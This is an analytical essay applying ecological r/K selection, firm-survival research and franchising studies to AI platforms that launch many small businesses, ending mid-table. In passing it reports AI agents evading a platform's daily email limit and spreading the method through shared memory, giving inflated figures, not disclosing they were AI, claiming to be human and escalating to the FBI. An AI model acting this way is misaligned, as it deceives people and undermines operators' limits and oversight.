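Ecologists call founding many cheap, short-lived organizations an r-strategy and founding a few costly, durable ones a K-strategy, after two letters in an equation for population growth. Some Pump.fun creators follow an r-strategy, launching more than 2,000 tokens a month and losing little when nearly all of them fail. A restaurant owner who puts years of savings into one business and needs it to last is following a K-strategy.

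### Where r and K come from

The logistic equation describes how fast a population of N members grows:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

Here r is the yearly growth per member when nothing is scarce, and K is the carrying capacity, the population size at which growth stops. (K is unrelated to κ, the cost term in the founding formula.) If r is 1 and K is 400, a population of 200 grows at a rate of 100 a year.

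The biologists Robert MacArthur and Edward O. Wilson introduced the terms r-selection and K-selection in 1967, in a book about island species. A species that has just reached an empty island gains most by breeding fast, and later, when the island is full, by needing less food than its rivals.

The same thing can happen in a market. Suppose a fast kind of firm has an r of 1 and a K of 400, an efficient kind has an r of 0.3 and a K of 600, and every firm competes equally with all the others. The fast kind grows faster while the market holds fewer than 350 firms, and the efficient kind grows faster after that. If the market starts with ten firms of each kind, it has about 330 fast firms and fewer than 40 efficient ones after six years. The efficient firms catch up in number after about 24 years and are eventually the only ones left.

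If a crisis or a new technology emptied this market every five years, the efficient firms would never catch up. *Density‐Dependent Natural Selection* (Roughgarden, 1971) similarly concludes that in living populations, selection in a harsh seasonal environment raises the growth rate (r) at the expense of carrying capacity (K), while a mild environment has the opposite effect.

Jack Brittain and John Freeman brought the idea to organizations in 1980 with a study of semiconductor makers. A new kind of device created a new market, and firms that could start quickly and cheaply entered it first. As the market filled, efficient producers displaced many of them, until another new device gave quick entrants another chance.

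Biologists have since largely replaced the r/K scheme with life-history theory, which asks how the risk of dying at each age affects when an organism breeds, how many offspring it has and how much it invests in each. Many species don't fit on a single scale from r to K. A cod can live for more than 20 years, like a K-strategist, but lays millions of eggs, like an r-strategist. The trade-off between growing fast at low density and at high density isn't universal either. Experimenters who bred fruit flies for eight generations in crowded or uncrowded conditions found that each population later grew faster than the other at the density it was bred at. But when they compared 25 other fly populations, they found no sign that those that grew fast at one density grew more slowly at the other.

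For organizations, too, speed matters most in an empty market and efficiency matters more once the market is full. But a launcher could switch strategies by founding hundreds of firms and then spending heavily on the few that survive their first months.

### What a success costs

If each launch costs c and a share p of launches succeed, a success costs c/p on average. At Pump.fun's graduation rate of 0.66 percent, a launcher needs about 152 launches per success, so each $100 of launch cost adds about $15,000 to the cost of a success. At a success rate of 20 percent, a launcher needs five, and the same $100 adds $500.

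Lower founding costs help founders who launch many short-lived firms the most, but any remaining cost per firm also hurts them the most. For example, a careful founder might spend $10,000 preparing a firm with a 20 percent chance of success, while a founder who launches many firms spends $1 generating each one, with a 0.66 percent chance. Both pay the same registration fee for each firm, but the careful founder pays it about 5 times per success on average, and the other about 150 times.

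| Fee per firm | Careful founder's cost per success | Launcher's cost per success |
|---|---|---|
| None | $50,000 | $150 |
| $249 (Naïve's price for an LLC) | $51,200 | $37,900 |
| $340 | $51,700 | $51,700 |
| $500 | $52,500 | $75,900 |

Without a fee, each of the launcher's successes costs less than a hundredth as much as one of the careful founder's, but a fee of $340 per firm removes the whole advantage. The launcher's time has the same effect as a fee. If it is worth $50 an hour, spending an hour checking each firm adds about $7,600 per success.

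The comparison also counts all successes equally. A token that graduates in four minutes is worth much less than a company with paying customers, and the launcher's 0.66 percent success rate would probably be lower if success meant the same thing for both.

### Polsia's companies

Polsia, a platform whose AI agents start and run small businesses, comes closest to an r-strategy with companies instead of tokens. Its founder, Ben Cera (Ben Broca in some reports), explained the terms to the podcaster Andrew Warner in *This AI generates $689K*. A user pays $49 a month and 20 percent of the company's revenue. Agents write the software, send emails and buy advertising, and every night one of them decides what to do next. Cera also planned a "fund", in which a user would pay perhaps $200 a month to run five companies at once and replace any that didn't work.

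Most of the coverage is about Polsia's own revenue. In March, *The one-person unicorn* (Garfinkle, 2026) reported Cera's claim of a $4.5 million run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a year). Garfinkle added that she is skeptical of such claims from AI start-ups. Cera later claimed $10 million. The Currency's *The rise of million dollar companies with just one employee* reports that he has 10,000 paying customers. None of these figures shows what the customers' companies earn.

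When Warner pressed him in *Is Polsia a $250M Scam?*, Cera said that about 10 percent of the companies had ever made a dollar and the most he had seen one make was three or four thousand dollars. About half of paying users left in their first month, and about half of the rest left in their second. These figures are all self-reported, and Cera declined to show Warner his payment records on screen.

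On those figures, a quarter of paying users remain after two months. If they kept leaving at that pace, about one in 4,000 would remain after a year, though Cera didn't have enough data for later months, and departures usually slow once people who were only curious have left. That pace equals about eight deaths per firm per year, close to the ten in the earlier example where cheap founding makes firms disposable. Restaurants, by comparison, lose about 17 percent in their first year. A user who stops paying could in principle move the business elsewhere, but Kurgan (2026, *Your ideas are useless*) tried the platform and found it hard to leave.

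Polsia's AI agent gave a much better figure, 85 percent retention in the second month, when it stood in for Cera in an interview with henrythe9th, *How a Solo Founder Cloned Himself With AI*. The agent may have meant something different by retention. Cera's number deserves more weight because he had a strong incentive to give a higher one.

*$30M for AISLOP* (2026), a hostile audit by a pseudonymous critic, used figures made public on Polsia's website on May 22, 2026. Of the 118,683 companies created, 7,437 (6.3 percent) were active. All 16 companies that Polsia showcased reported no revenue. Payments connected with users' companies came to 3.7 percent of the $9.7 million run rate, or about $30,000 a month.

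The average active company took in about $4 a month if that $30,000 is everything customers paid, or about $20 if it is only Polsia's 20 percent share. Both are below the $49 subscription, so the typical owner was losing money even before paying for advertising. This rough estimate leaves out companies that collect their money outside Polsia, and the audit doesn't explain what counts as active. But the estimate is consistent with Cera's statement that about nine in ten companies had never earned anything.

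There is little independent evidence. Todasco, in *The Startup Slop Problem*, signed up for a free trial and let the AI agents choose the business idea. Within minutes they had created Moneta, a company meant to catch payment fraud, with a website and a simple working dashboard. It made no sales in 72 hours. The test shows how little the founder has to do, but one company over three days can't show how long such firms last.

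For Polsia, replacing a company is also cheaper than keeping it going. The audit found that one set-up run cost Polsia $0.79. Cera told Warner that a programming task cost about a dollar while a company's code was simple, but $30 to $50 once the code had grown complicated. At those prices, a launcher with a struggling company could create dozens of new ones for the cost of one repair. Better programming agents might reverse this, and Cera was already rebuilding Polsia's agents to reuse standard parts.

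### Failures that count against later firms

The c/p formula assumes that p stays the same however many firms a launcher founds. But p probably falls as the number of firms grows, because lower founding costs don't make customers' attention easier to get. Cera said in the first interview that cold email, meaning sales messages to strangers, is becoming less effective because AI has flooded people with it.

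Kurgan's data show cheap firms clustering around the same ideas. He collected 24,860 start-up pitches that Polsia's bot posted in one week in May 2026 and grouped them by meaning. About 59 percent fell into 51 dense themes, averaging 287 pitches each. Most of the ideas came from the AI, so the clusters partly reflect what a language model tends to suggest. But a launcher who relies on the same model will get the same suggestions, and the launcher's firms will compete with one another and with everyone else's.

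A launcher's failures may also count against its later firms. If each launch lowers the success rate of all the launcher's later ones by a fraction d, the total number of successes it can expect, however many firms it founds, is

p + p(1 − d) + p(1 − d)² + … = p/d

With p at 0.66 percent and d at 1 percent, an unlimited number of launches would produce an expected 0.66 successes. If d is 0.1 percent, the expected total is 6.6. For a careful founder with a 20 percent success rate, the same two values of d give limits of 20 and 200 successes, but the founder would run out of money long before reaching either.

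Todasco gives a reason to think d is close to zero. He compares mass founding to an old fraud in which someone sends different stock tips to thousands of people and then asks for money from those whose tips happened to come true. They never learn about the wrong tips. Similarly, the customers of the one firm that works may never hear of the hundreds that didn't. He expects one such company to win a customer, get a good review and raise millions from investors.

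His argument works only if nothing connects the failed firms to the successful one, but Polsia's companies sent their sales emails from a shared domain, so a mail provider that blocked one company's spam could have blocked the others too. Their agents also shared a memory of useful tricks, which increased this risk. When one agent found a way around Polsia's daily limit on sales emails, it saved the method there, and agents working for other companies used it. Cera deleted the shared memory. He maintained that spam complaints were low and the domain still had a good reputation, but nobody has checked this.

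The shared memory passed on a helpful trick as easily as the harmful one. According to Polsia's agent, one company's agent found that emojis in subject lines brought more replies, and the others could then use the finding.

Cera planned to stop sales emails from the shared domain and let companies send them from domains they buy themselves. That would make it harder for one company's spam to damage the others. It would also add a cost to every launch, which would fall hardest on disposable firms.

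### When each strategy should prevail

Which strategy does better should depend mainly on how long an opening lasts and how much a failure costs the launcher and its customers.

| | Failure is cheap | Failure is costly |
|---|---|---|
| **Opening lasts weeks or months** | Many disposable firms, as with tokens or merchandise for a passing joke | Established firms that branch out, as with medical supplies in an epidemic |
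| **Opening lasts years** | Many launches, then heavy spending on the survivors, as with apps and newsletters | A few durable firms, as with payroll, insurance and restaurants |

When a firm fails, the customer's loss matters as much as the founder's. Few businesses would want to be the first customer of a payroll company that might close before the end of the month, but a person who buys a novelty T-shirt risks only $20 and doesn't care whether the seller exists next year. AI can make failure much cheaper for the founders of both kinds of firm, but a payroll company's failure would still be expensive for its customers.

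Where disposable firms prevail, traits that help a firm get started, such as the ability to pass a bank's identity check, should spread. Reserves and resistance to closure should stay rare unless whoever launched the firms has stopped monitoring them. Where durable firms prevail, reserves, long contracts and resistance to change should build up, though only some of these serve customers.

The mixed strategy may be the riskiest, because a firm gets the money to last once it looks good in a short trial. A template that misleads buyers could pass the trial, and the launcher would then pay to make it durable. Waiting longer before investing would help, since refunds and complaints take time to arrive.

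If most of Polsia's companies earn nothing, each survives for as long as its owner is willing to pay the subscription, whether or not it has customers. Cera says the product gives users an AI that emails them every day and "believes in their idea". Encouraging progress reports would then be a self-perpetuating trait, because a company whose agent reported honestly that nobody wanted the product might close sooner than one whose agent always had a promising next step. Cera has tried to counter this by making the agent argue with owners who keep adding features before they have any users, since he wants companies that make money and therefore stay. Polsia could find out which tendency is stronger by looking at companies with no sales and comparing how long owners keep paying after encouraging reports and after discouraging ones.

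## Whether copied firms escape the high failure rate of new ones

Polsia's figures suggest that most firms launched in bulk close early. Copies of a firm that already works might do better, because their methods aren't new. Evidence from franchising, the closest human equivalent, suggests that copying improves a firm's chances of survival slightly in its first year or two and hardly at all after that. A single fault can also close many copies at once, which rarely happens to firms that people found separately.

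### How failure changes with age

Arthur Stinchcombe argued in 1965 that new organizations fail partly because they lack ties to customers, their members have to learn their roles, which takes time and causes mistakes, and those members are often strangers who don't yet know whom to trust. In a passage that Hudson quotes in *Liability of Newness*, he adds that new types of organization are especially likely to involve roles that nobody has learned yet. A new bakery can hire experienced bakers, but the first car factory couldn't hire anyone who had worked in one.

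John Freeman, Glenn Carroll and Michael Hannan tested the idea in 1983 on US labor unions, semiconductor makers and newspapers. Death rates fell steadily with age, which fits the view that selection favors older and more reliable organizations. Andrew Henderson's 1999 summary of the research, reproduced in tomsekiguchi's *Age dependence* (2007), also describes two rival patterns.

Under one of them, failure peaks after an initial period. Josef Brüderl and Rudolf Schüssler reported this for German businesses in 1990, and Mark Fichman and Daniel Levinthal explained it in 1991 as the end of a "honeymoon". A new organization starts with a stock of money and goodwill, and it rarely closes until the stock runs down. *Brighter prospects* (Lafontaine, Zapletal and Zhang, 2019) reports that among US shops, restaurants and service businesses that opened between 2003 and 2007, 87 percent lasted one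 year, 73 percent two years and 63 percent three. So 13 percent closed in the first year, 16 percent of the remainder in the second, and 14 percent of those left in the third. Luo and Stark's restaurants had a similar early peak. The peak doesn't prove that firms learn, since random-walk models, in which a firm's money changes only by luck, produce it too.

In the other rival pattern, failure rises with age. David Barron, Elizabeth West and Michael Hannan found this in 1994 among New York City credit unions, once they controlled for size. Young organizations are mostly small, and small ones fail more often, so size can hide the effect of age. Suppose that small firms fail at 10 percent a year when new and 12 percent when old, and large firms at 3 percent when new and 4 percent when old. If nine in ten new firms are small but only three in ten old ones are, 9.3 percent of new firms and 6.4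 percent of old ones fail each year. The overall failure rate falls with age even though it rises with age among both small and large firms.

If new firms fail because they are still learning, a copied firm can avoid much of that risk. If they fail when their starting money runs out, copying helps only when the template makes money. If age itself harms firms, a launcher should prefer a fresh copy to an old firm.

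### What a copy inherits and what it must earn

A copied AI-run firm inherits its roles, because every copy starts with the same prompts, which fix which agent orders stock and which one answers complaints. But agents don't always follow the rules they have. Luna, an AI agent, manages Andon Market, a San Francisco shop that the start-up Andon Labs opened in April 2026. In August it dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. According to Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, Luna had written the relevant policy itself, then forgotten it and needed a reminder.

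Trust among strangers is a smaller problem if the firm employs no people. Its agents usually run on the same model, and the launcher has already seen them work together. The problem returns as soon as the firm hires someone. Luna, which runs a shop in San Francisco, didn't always tell job candidates that it was an AI, and it left the shop short of staff during its busiest hours at the weekend, according to *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, bzh.life's Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg report. Andon Labs is the workers' legal employer, and its human staff handle personnel matters.

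Copying helps a new firm least in winning customers, because a copy that trades under its own name starts without a reputation. A copy that trades under the template's name shares the template's reputation, but that reputation suffers when another copy cheats someone.

The copy must also earn enough to replace its starting money. Andon Labs gave Luna $100,000 and signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). That money would cover just over 13 months' rent, with nothing left for goods or wages. Luna estimated that the shop had to earn about $500 a day to break even, and bzh.life reports an early loss of about $13,000, which a copy of the shop would repeat.

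The template a firm copies may itself be new. *Factors for New Franchise Success*, published by MIT Sloan, draws on a study of 157 new franchise companies, about three-quarters of which failed within twelve years. *Paradise Lost*, a study of American communes between 1609 and 1965, separates the age of an organization from the age of its design. Communes became less likely to fail as they matured and more likely to fail as they grew old, while older designs benefited from greater acceptance. A new firm with an old design therefore has some of the advantages of age. Many AI launchers' templates are only weeks or months old, so firms that copy them lack this advantage, and Stinchcombe's point about new types of organization applies to them.

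### How franchised outlets fare

A franchisee pays for the right to open an outlet under an established name and runs it according to the franchisor's manual. The outlet is a new firm, but it uses existing methods and a name customers already know, so it should avoid much of the liability of newness.

Lafontaine and colleagues followed about 9,000 businesses that opened in 2002, 2007 or 2012 in trades where franchising is common. Each was its owner's only business, and 13 percent were franchises. After one year, 97 percent of the franchises and 91 percent of the independents were still open. After two years, the figures were 88 and 81 percent. Franchises failed a third as often as independents in the first year but almost as often in the second, when 9 percent of the remaining franchises and 11 percent of the remaining independents failed.

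Part of the gap comes from who buys a franchise. Franchisees tended to be older and better educated, and more of them had bank loans. Controlling for such differences reduced the advantage to about 5 percentage points after one year and 6 after two. Among businesses that had lasted two years, franchises had no measurable advantage in the third. Lafontaine and colleagues also tried a stricter method, based on how common franchising is in a state and industry, to separate the effect of the franchise from the effect of who buys one. Its estimates were too imprecise to rule out zero effect.

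Franchisors also reject some applicants. Lafontaine and colleagues used bank loans to estimate how much of franchises' survival advantage comes from this screening. Independent businesses with a bank loan were 3.5 percentage points more likely to survive the first year than those without one, probably because banks reject weak applicants. A loan made no clear difference for franchises, which suggests that franchisors had already screened out weak applicants. Among businesses with loans, franchises still had a survival rate 3 to 10 percentage points higher than independents. Lafontaine and colleagues attribute this gap to know-how and the brand, and conclude that screening and these benefits matter about equally.

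A copied AI-run firm would miss much of this advantage. If half of the 5 points comes from screening, someone who opens every firm the software proposes gets only the other 2 or 3. Some of those come from a recognized brand, which most copied firms don't have.

*Firms Started As Franchises Have Lower Survival Rates* (Bates, 1994) examined 20,554 firms that had opened between 1984 and 1987 and were active in 1987. By late 1991, 34.7 percent of the franchisees had closed, compared with 28.0 percent of the other firms, even though the franchisees had started with almost three times as much capital, about $86,000 on average. Bates suggests that the fees they paid to the franchisor may have outweighed the benefits.

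Bates's sample leaves out firms that opened and closed before 1987, so it misses many of the early failures in which Lafontaine and colleagues find the franchise advantage. Bates also counts a business as surviving if a new owner keeps it open, whereas the Census data that Lafontaine's team used record a sale as a closure. In a later paper, *Survival Patterns Among Newcomers to Franchising*, Bates compared two data sets and found that franchises survived more often than independent businesses among outlets belonging to corporations, but less often among young firms. So the franchise effect is small enough for the choice of sample to reverse it.

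If fees are the explanation, a company on an AI platform such as Polsia also has to earn more than an independent one to last as long.

### Outlets that depart from the template

Winter, Szulanski and colleagues (2012), in *Reproducing Knowledge*, studied whether franchised outlets do better when they copy the template exactly, using records from one large US chain that sells business services, office supplies and photocopying. A 2007 version of the study, summarized in MIT Sloan Management Review's *How to Replicate Success*, covered nearly 2,500 outlets that opened between 1991 and 2001. The franchisor recommended 12 products and a share of sales for each, from 36 percent for the largest to 2 percent for the smallest.

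During the study period, 111 outlets closed. Outlets were twice as likely to fail if their product mix differed from the recommendation by one standard deviation, a fairly large departure, or if an unusually large share of their sales came from products that weren't on the list. These estimates allow for the outlet's size, past growth and nearby competitors. The researchers think a small change can disturb other parts of the business. A shop that adds a new product may have to hire and train differently, and the owner can't easily tell which parts of the template make it work.

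Causation could partly run the other way, since an owner whose copying business is failing may start selling greeting cards out of desperation. Controlling for past growth removes some but not all of this problem. Also, only 4.4 percent of the outlets closed, so doubling the risk would raise it to perhaps 9 percent. The researchers had no data on costs, so they couldn't tell whether exact copies were more profitable or only lasted longer.

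Robert Jensen, one of the four researchers, also studied people who had bought the right to build networks of Mail Boxes Etc. franchises in 23 countries. BYU News' *When innovation hurts* reports that the company gave them a 52-week plan. Growth slowed in Austria, where the licensee adapted the plan early. The Canadian licensee followed it exactly at first and changed it later, with better results. Jensen concludes that people should understand a business before they change it. The two countries only illustrate his advice, but it matches the pattern in the American chain.

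Software can follow a template far more exactly than shop owners do, so copied AI-run firms should get any benefit that exact copying offers, but only if the template is sound. Franchisors usually sell a method that has already worked in several places, while an AI launcher can make a thousand exact copies of a firm that has never had a customer.

### One fault in a thousand firms

Suppose a launcher runs 1,000 firms, and each has a 10 percent chance of failing in a given year. On average, 100 fail. If the failures are independent, the standard deviation is √(1,000 × 0.1 × 0.9), or about 9. If the firms are identical and only one common fault can close them, each year there is a 10 percent chance that all 1,000 fail, and otherwise none do. The average is still 100, but the standard deviation is 300.

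Most launchers would fall between these extremes. A launcher might use several templates, or its firms might share some faults but also have their own accidents.

| 1,000 firms, 100 failures a year on average | Standard deviation | Chance of losing half or more in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 9 | almost 0 |
| 100 templates, each failing as a block | 30 | almost 0 |
| 10 templates, each failing as a block | 95 | 0.2% |
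| One template, 2 of the 10 points of risk shared | 129 | 2% |
| One template, all of the risk shared | 300 | 10% |

If copied firms share even a fifth of their risk, the number of failures varies about 14 times as much as it would among independent firms. Using ten templates instead of one cuts the variation to about a third and makes it extremely unlikely that every firm will fail in the same year.

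A shared fault is also hard to detect. If 1,000 independent firms last a year without a failure, their true failure rate is almost certainly below 1 percent. If 1,000 identical firms do the same, the launcher has effectively watched one firm for a year. Suppose the copies have a 10 percent risk each year of all failing together. There is then a 59 percent chance that none fail in the first five years, and the launcher might conclude that the template is safe. Copied firms could therefore have much better early survival figures than independent firms without being any safer.

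Shared faults could also produce the sudden collapses that the density model can't explain. If most firms in a market were copied from one template, a single fault could put them out of business within days, and the market would then be open to anyone launching firms with a different design.

### The same agent, different results

No study has yet followed a large set of copied AI-run firms, but a benchmark shows how much identical agents can differ. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Backlund and Petersson ran each AI model five times with the same instructions for running a simulated vending machine. The agent starts with $500, pays $2 a day, and has to find wholesalers, order goods by email, set prices and send an assistant program to stock the machine. Each run lasts up to 2,000 messages, and the score is the value of the agent's cash and stock at the end.

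Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best performer, ended with $2,218 on average, compared with $844 for a person who tried the task once. But it gained money in only three of its five runs. Its worst run made no sales and ended with $476. The other losing run must have ended with between that and $500, so the three successful runs averaged about $3,400. The model and instructions were the same each time, but the simulated wholesalers and customers varied a little, as they would for real firms.

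In the worst run, the agent tried to stock the machine before its goods had arrived. It misread the rules, decided that the business had failed and announced its closure. When the $2 fee kept being charged, it reported a cybercrime to the FBI. It still had 95 percent of its money, so a larger cash reserve wouldn't have saved it. In a separate test with GPT-4o mini, giving the agent $2,500 instead of $500 raised sales only slightly, but giving it $100 reduced them considerably.

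Different models usually failed for the same reason. A wholesaler's email gave an expected delivery date, and the agent assumed the goods had arrived by that morning, though they sometimes came later in the day. The assistant program returned an error, and the agent then spent its time on a problem that waiting a few hours would have solved.

Identical agents can share a fault without failing together, because each run met the late delivery at a different time or recovered from it differently. If copies fail independently at a rate of 40 percent, about 400 out of a thousand would fail, give or take 15. The 40 percent comes from five runs, so the true rate could be anywhere between about 5 and 85 percent. Copies fail together when something triggers the fault in all of them at once. If a thousand copies bought from one wholesaler that moved its deliveries from morning to afternoon, they would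 all meet the same problem in the same week.

The agents also got worse as their runs went on. Claude 3.5 Sonnet stopped selling after 102 days on average, about four-fifths of the way through its runs, and every model became less active after roughly 120 days. Backlund and Petersson checked whether the agents declined because their memory had filled up. Sonnet's memory was full after 51 days, and across nine models the day memory filled was only weakly correlated with the day sales stopped (0.17). Whatever the cause, the decline resembles that of the credit unions that became more likely to fail with age. A launcher might do better to replace such an agent with a fresh copy every few months, which would make durable firms less attractive.

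Most of these models came out in 2024, and newer ones are far more capable, but they still have difficulty running several machines. *AutoVend* (2026) tested five agents on a network of vending machines that share a warehouse, where every restocking visit costs money. Four of the five did worse than a simple rule-based inventory program. Someone who wanted to launch a thousand reliable vending firms might do better to copy the rules and use the agent only for tasks the rules can't cover.

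### AI-run shops with real customers

Andon Labs has also put agents in charge of real businesses. In 2025 it worked with Anthropic to have an agent called Claudius run a vending machine in Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters. Observer reported that Claudius at first lost money, claimed to be a human in a blue blazer, and let employees talk it into steep discounts. Its operators then tried to fix these problems.

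Andon Labs also supplied the hardware and software integration for a vending machine that went bankrupt after Wall Street Journal reporters manipulated it into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). With both machines, people could persuade the agent to sell too cheaply. A weakness like this lets customers cause many copies to fail together, because a trick that works on one copy probably works on the others, and anyone can publish it. A late delivery affects one firm at a time, and although human shopkeepers can also be fooled, the same trick rarely works on all of them.

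Andon Market was doing badly in the latest reports. According to Slashdot, an SFGATE reporter who visited in September 2026 found no customers, nothing useful for sale and a shop that was losing money fast. That was only one visit, but it fits the early loss, and bzh.life mentions that Luna had ordered too many kinds of scented candle. Andon Labs also runs a café in Stockholm through an agent called Mona. The headline of PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) is more positive, but the article describes the café two weeks after Mona took over, and even a badly run café can last that long on its opening money and the neighbors' curiosity.

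None of these shops is a copy of another, so their different results can't show how much of the outcome is luck. Their survival is also weak evidence of how well the agents run them. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for Andon Market except as marketing for Andon Labs, whose founders say they opened it to learn what agents can and can't do. For either purpose, Andon Labs could keep the shop open without customers for as long as it is willing to pay the rent.

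## How far survival depends on a firm's traits and how far on chance

If most closures are due to luck, a population can lose thousands of firms a year and keep the same mix of traits. Among human-run firms, better firms survive more often, but the link is so weak that luck alone can produce several patterns that researchers have credited to learning or fitness.

### A thousand identical firms

In 1991 Daniel Levinthal, one of the two researchers behind the "honeymoon" explanation, proposed a model in which no firm is better than any other. Each firm starts with some capital, which rises and falls at random as demand shifts and competitors act, and the firm closes when its capital falls to a lower limit. Denrell, Fang and Liu (2015), in *Chance Explanations in the Management Sciences*, treat the model as a chance explanation, meaning one that derives a regular pattern from random variation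 among identical units.

Suppose 1,000 firms each start with $6,000, and every month each firm gains or loses $1,000 with equal odds. A firm closes when its money runs out. The expected results are:

| Year | Firms open at the start | Closures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 92 | 9.2% |
| 2 | 908 | 137 | 15.1% |
| 3 | 770 | 94 | 12.3% |
| 4 | 676 | 68 | 10.0% |
| 5 | 608 | 51 | 8.4% |
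| 10 | 434 | 20 | 4.6% |

No firm can close before its sixth month, so the first year is fairly safe. The closure rate peaks in the second year and then falls, because the firms still open are mostly those whose early wins moved them away from zero. A different starting sum would move the peak. Among the US shops, restaurants and service businesses that Lafontaine and colleagues studied, the closure rate over the first three years was also highest in the second, though by a smaller margin.

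After ten years, the roughly 414 remaining firms hold about $14,500 each on average. Gains and losses cancel out over the whole population, so these firms now hold the original $6 million. A copy of one of them that started with $6,000 would be as likely to fail as any other new firm, however fit the survivor looks, because copying reproduces a firm's methods but not the bank balance that kept it safe.

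Even if a model can produce a pattern from luck, something else may have produced it in real firms. Denrell and colleagues note that the differences researchers can measure between firms and industries explain little of the variation in growth and profit. But they accept that variation often seems random because we don't know its causes. For example, a bakery that does well because of a gifted baker will look lucky if the data don't cover baking skill.

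Even a large advantage shows up slowly in survival rates. Suppose half of the 1,000 firms gain money in 55 percent of months instead of 50. Each of these better firms then makes an average of $100 more a month, or $6,000 over five years, which equals its starting money. After one year, 95 percent of the better firms and 91 percent of the ordinary ones are still open, so a surviving firm has only a 51 percent chance of being one of the better ones. After five years, the survival rates are about 79 and 56 percent, and that chance has risen to 59 percent.

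### Copying a lucky firm

Luck can also mislead a launcher who chooses which firms to copy. Suppose two identical firms have monthly profits that differ only by chance, and a launcher compares their total profits each month for ten months. There is a 35 percent chance that the same firm leads at all ten checks, and only a 6 percent chance that each leads at five. The lead changes hands less often than most people would expect because early luck stays in the running total, and later luck is as likely to widen the gap as to narrow it. Denrell argued in 2004 that this can explain why some companies stay more profitable than others for years without being better.

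Copying the richest survivors also favors firms that gamble. Among firms that start with $6,000, some win or lose $1,000 a month and others win or lose $3,000, and neither kind makes money on average. After a year, about 91 percent of the cautious firms are still open, with an average of $6,600 each, compared with 42 percent of the gamblers, with an average of $14,300 each.

The same reasoning offers another explanation for why, in some studies, organizations that had faced more competition were more likely to survive later. William Barnett, who did much of this research, attributed the effect partly to learning. But competition could also push firms into risky changes that help some and harm others. If the harmed firms closed, the remaining ones would be stronger on average without having learned anything.

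Popular templates have a further advantage. If a thousand firms use one template and ten use another that is equally good, the best performer will come from the popular template about 99 times out of 100. Founders who imitate the best performer then make the popular template more common. David Strang and Michael Macy used this mechanism in 2001 to explain management fads, which can spread even when every adopter looks at results before choosing.

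Chance may also explain some of the evidence for crowding. Denrell and Kovács built a model in 2008 in which the number of firms in an industry is equally likely to rise or fall by one in each period, however many firms there are. They then looked only at industries that had become large, because researchers rarely have data on the others. As density increased, entry rose and then fell, while exit fell and then rose, as in Hannan and Freeman's model, even though neither legitimation nor competition played any part. This makes the curves weaker evidence for those two forces, but the French evidence of displaced jobs doesn't depend on them.

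### Profit, efficiency and closure

Efficiency is only one of the traits that affect which human-run firms close. Economists had long measured productivity by revenue, because most surveys record sales in money. Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008), in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency*, studied industries with separate data on each producer's prices and quantities. They found that producers who produce more from the same inputs tend to charge lower prices, so revenue understates their efficiency.

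For example, two factories might each spend $100 on inputs. The first makes 120 boxes and sells them for $1 each, and the second makes 100 and sells them for $1.30 each. The first is 20 percent more efficient, but the second takes in $130 to the first's $120. The second factory's customers may pay more because its boxes are better, it is nearby, or they signed a long contract. If the second factory outlasts the first, a study that measures productivity by revenue would show that the more productive factory survived.

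Foster and colleagues found that efficiency and demand each affect survival, and that earlier work had understated both effects by mixing them. The market therefore selects for profitability, and an inefficient firm can survive if buyers will pay its prices. Strong demand often reflects quality, but contracts that customers can't easily leave also raise demand. Such self-perpetuating traits could therefore spread among AI-run firms through ordinary market competition, without any launcher making a mistake.

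Firms' growth also depends on their productivity, and that link has weakened in the United States. Decker, Haltiwanger and colleagues (2020), in *Changing Business Dynamism and Productivity*, asked why fewer jobs now move between firms as some expand and others shrink or close. They found that businesses were adjusting their employment less in response to productivity shocks, even though the shocks hitting individual businesses had become more varied. Their earlier draft (2018) estimated that after 2000, young high-tech firms responded only half as strongly in manufacturing, and two-thirds as strongly in the whole economy, as at the peak in the 1990s.

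In the Price equation, selection equals β times the variance of the trait. If fitness is employment growth and the trait is productivity, β measures how strongly firms' employment growth responds to their productivity. If β falls to two-thirds of its old value, the variance has to rise by half, and the standard deviation by about 22 percent, to keep selection as strong as before. Decker and colleagues report suggestive evidence that weaker responsiveness has held back productivity.

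*Should-Read*, a commentary from the Washington think tank Equitable Growth, objected that the years after 2000 include the 2008–09 recession and the earlier years include nothing like it. The objection is fair but may not be decisive, because Decker and colleagues compare businesses within the same industry. A shock that hit all of those businesses equally would not by itself change how the more productive ones grew relative to the others. The recession could still have mattered if productive young firms couldn't borrow to expand. Estimates that left out the recession years would test this.

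Decker and colleagues' result concerns hiring, so it doesn't show that closures have become more random. For an AI-run firm with no employees, the equivalent of hiring is its launcher adding computing power or copies after good results. A launcher's software could do this within hours, which might make β much larger than among human employers. The software could also expand a firm after a good week that was due to luck.

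### Mass deaths and early deaths

A shock that closes most firms at once can leave the mix of traits almost unchanged, and if it closes them at random, it mainly causes drift, meaning chance changes in that mix. Suppose 100 of 1,000 firms have a useful trait and a platform ban closes 900 at random. On average, 10 of the 100 survivors have the trait, but the number typically varies by about 3 either way, so the trait's share could easily end up at 7 or 13 percent. Selection would take about six generations to raise the share of a trait with a 5 percent advantage from 10 to 13 percent.

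The 900 deaths also amount to one event. If the ban closed every firm that used one payment provider, it would select strongly for firms that used another, but a ban by the second provider a year later would reverse the result. The token deaths after the October 2025 crash may likewise be closer to one test than to millions.

Early closure also limits selection because a firm can die before some of its traits have had any effect. Of 3,845 attempts to start a car maker in the United States, only 11 percent, or about 420, ever reached production, according to Stanford's business school. The other 3,400 or so failed before anyone could buy their cars, so their deaths couldn't have selected for reliable engines or cheap assembly. They could have selected for the ability to raise money and find suppliers.

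An AI-run firm that its launcher closes after five weeks may have shown that it can open a bank account and attract a first customer, but it hasn't shown how it handles a refund dispute, a tax return or a supplier who raises prices.

### Selection per year

As a simple approximation, suppose launchers replace closed firms by copying the open ones at random. The ratio of firms with a trait to firms without it then grows at a rate of about m·v a year, where m is turnover, measured as deaths per firm per year, and v is the share of those deaths that the trait prevents. The table compares slow turnover with turnover a hundred times faster in the two cases discussed earlier and in a third, where the trait takes time to work.

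| Situation | m | v | m·v | Time from 1% of firms to half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
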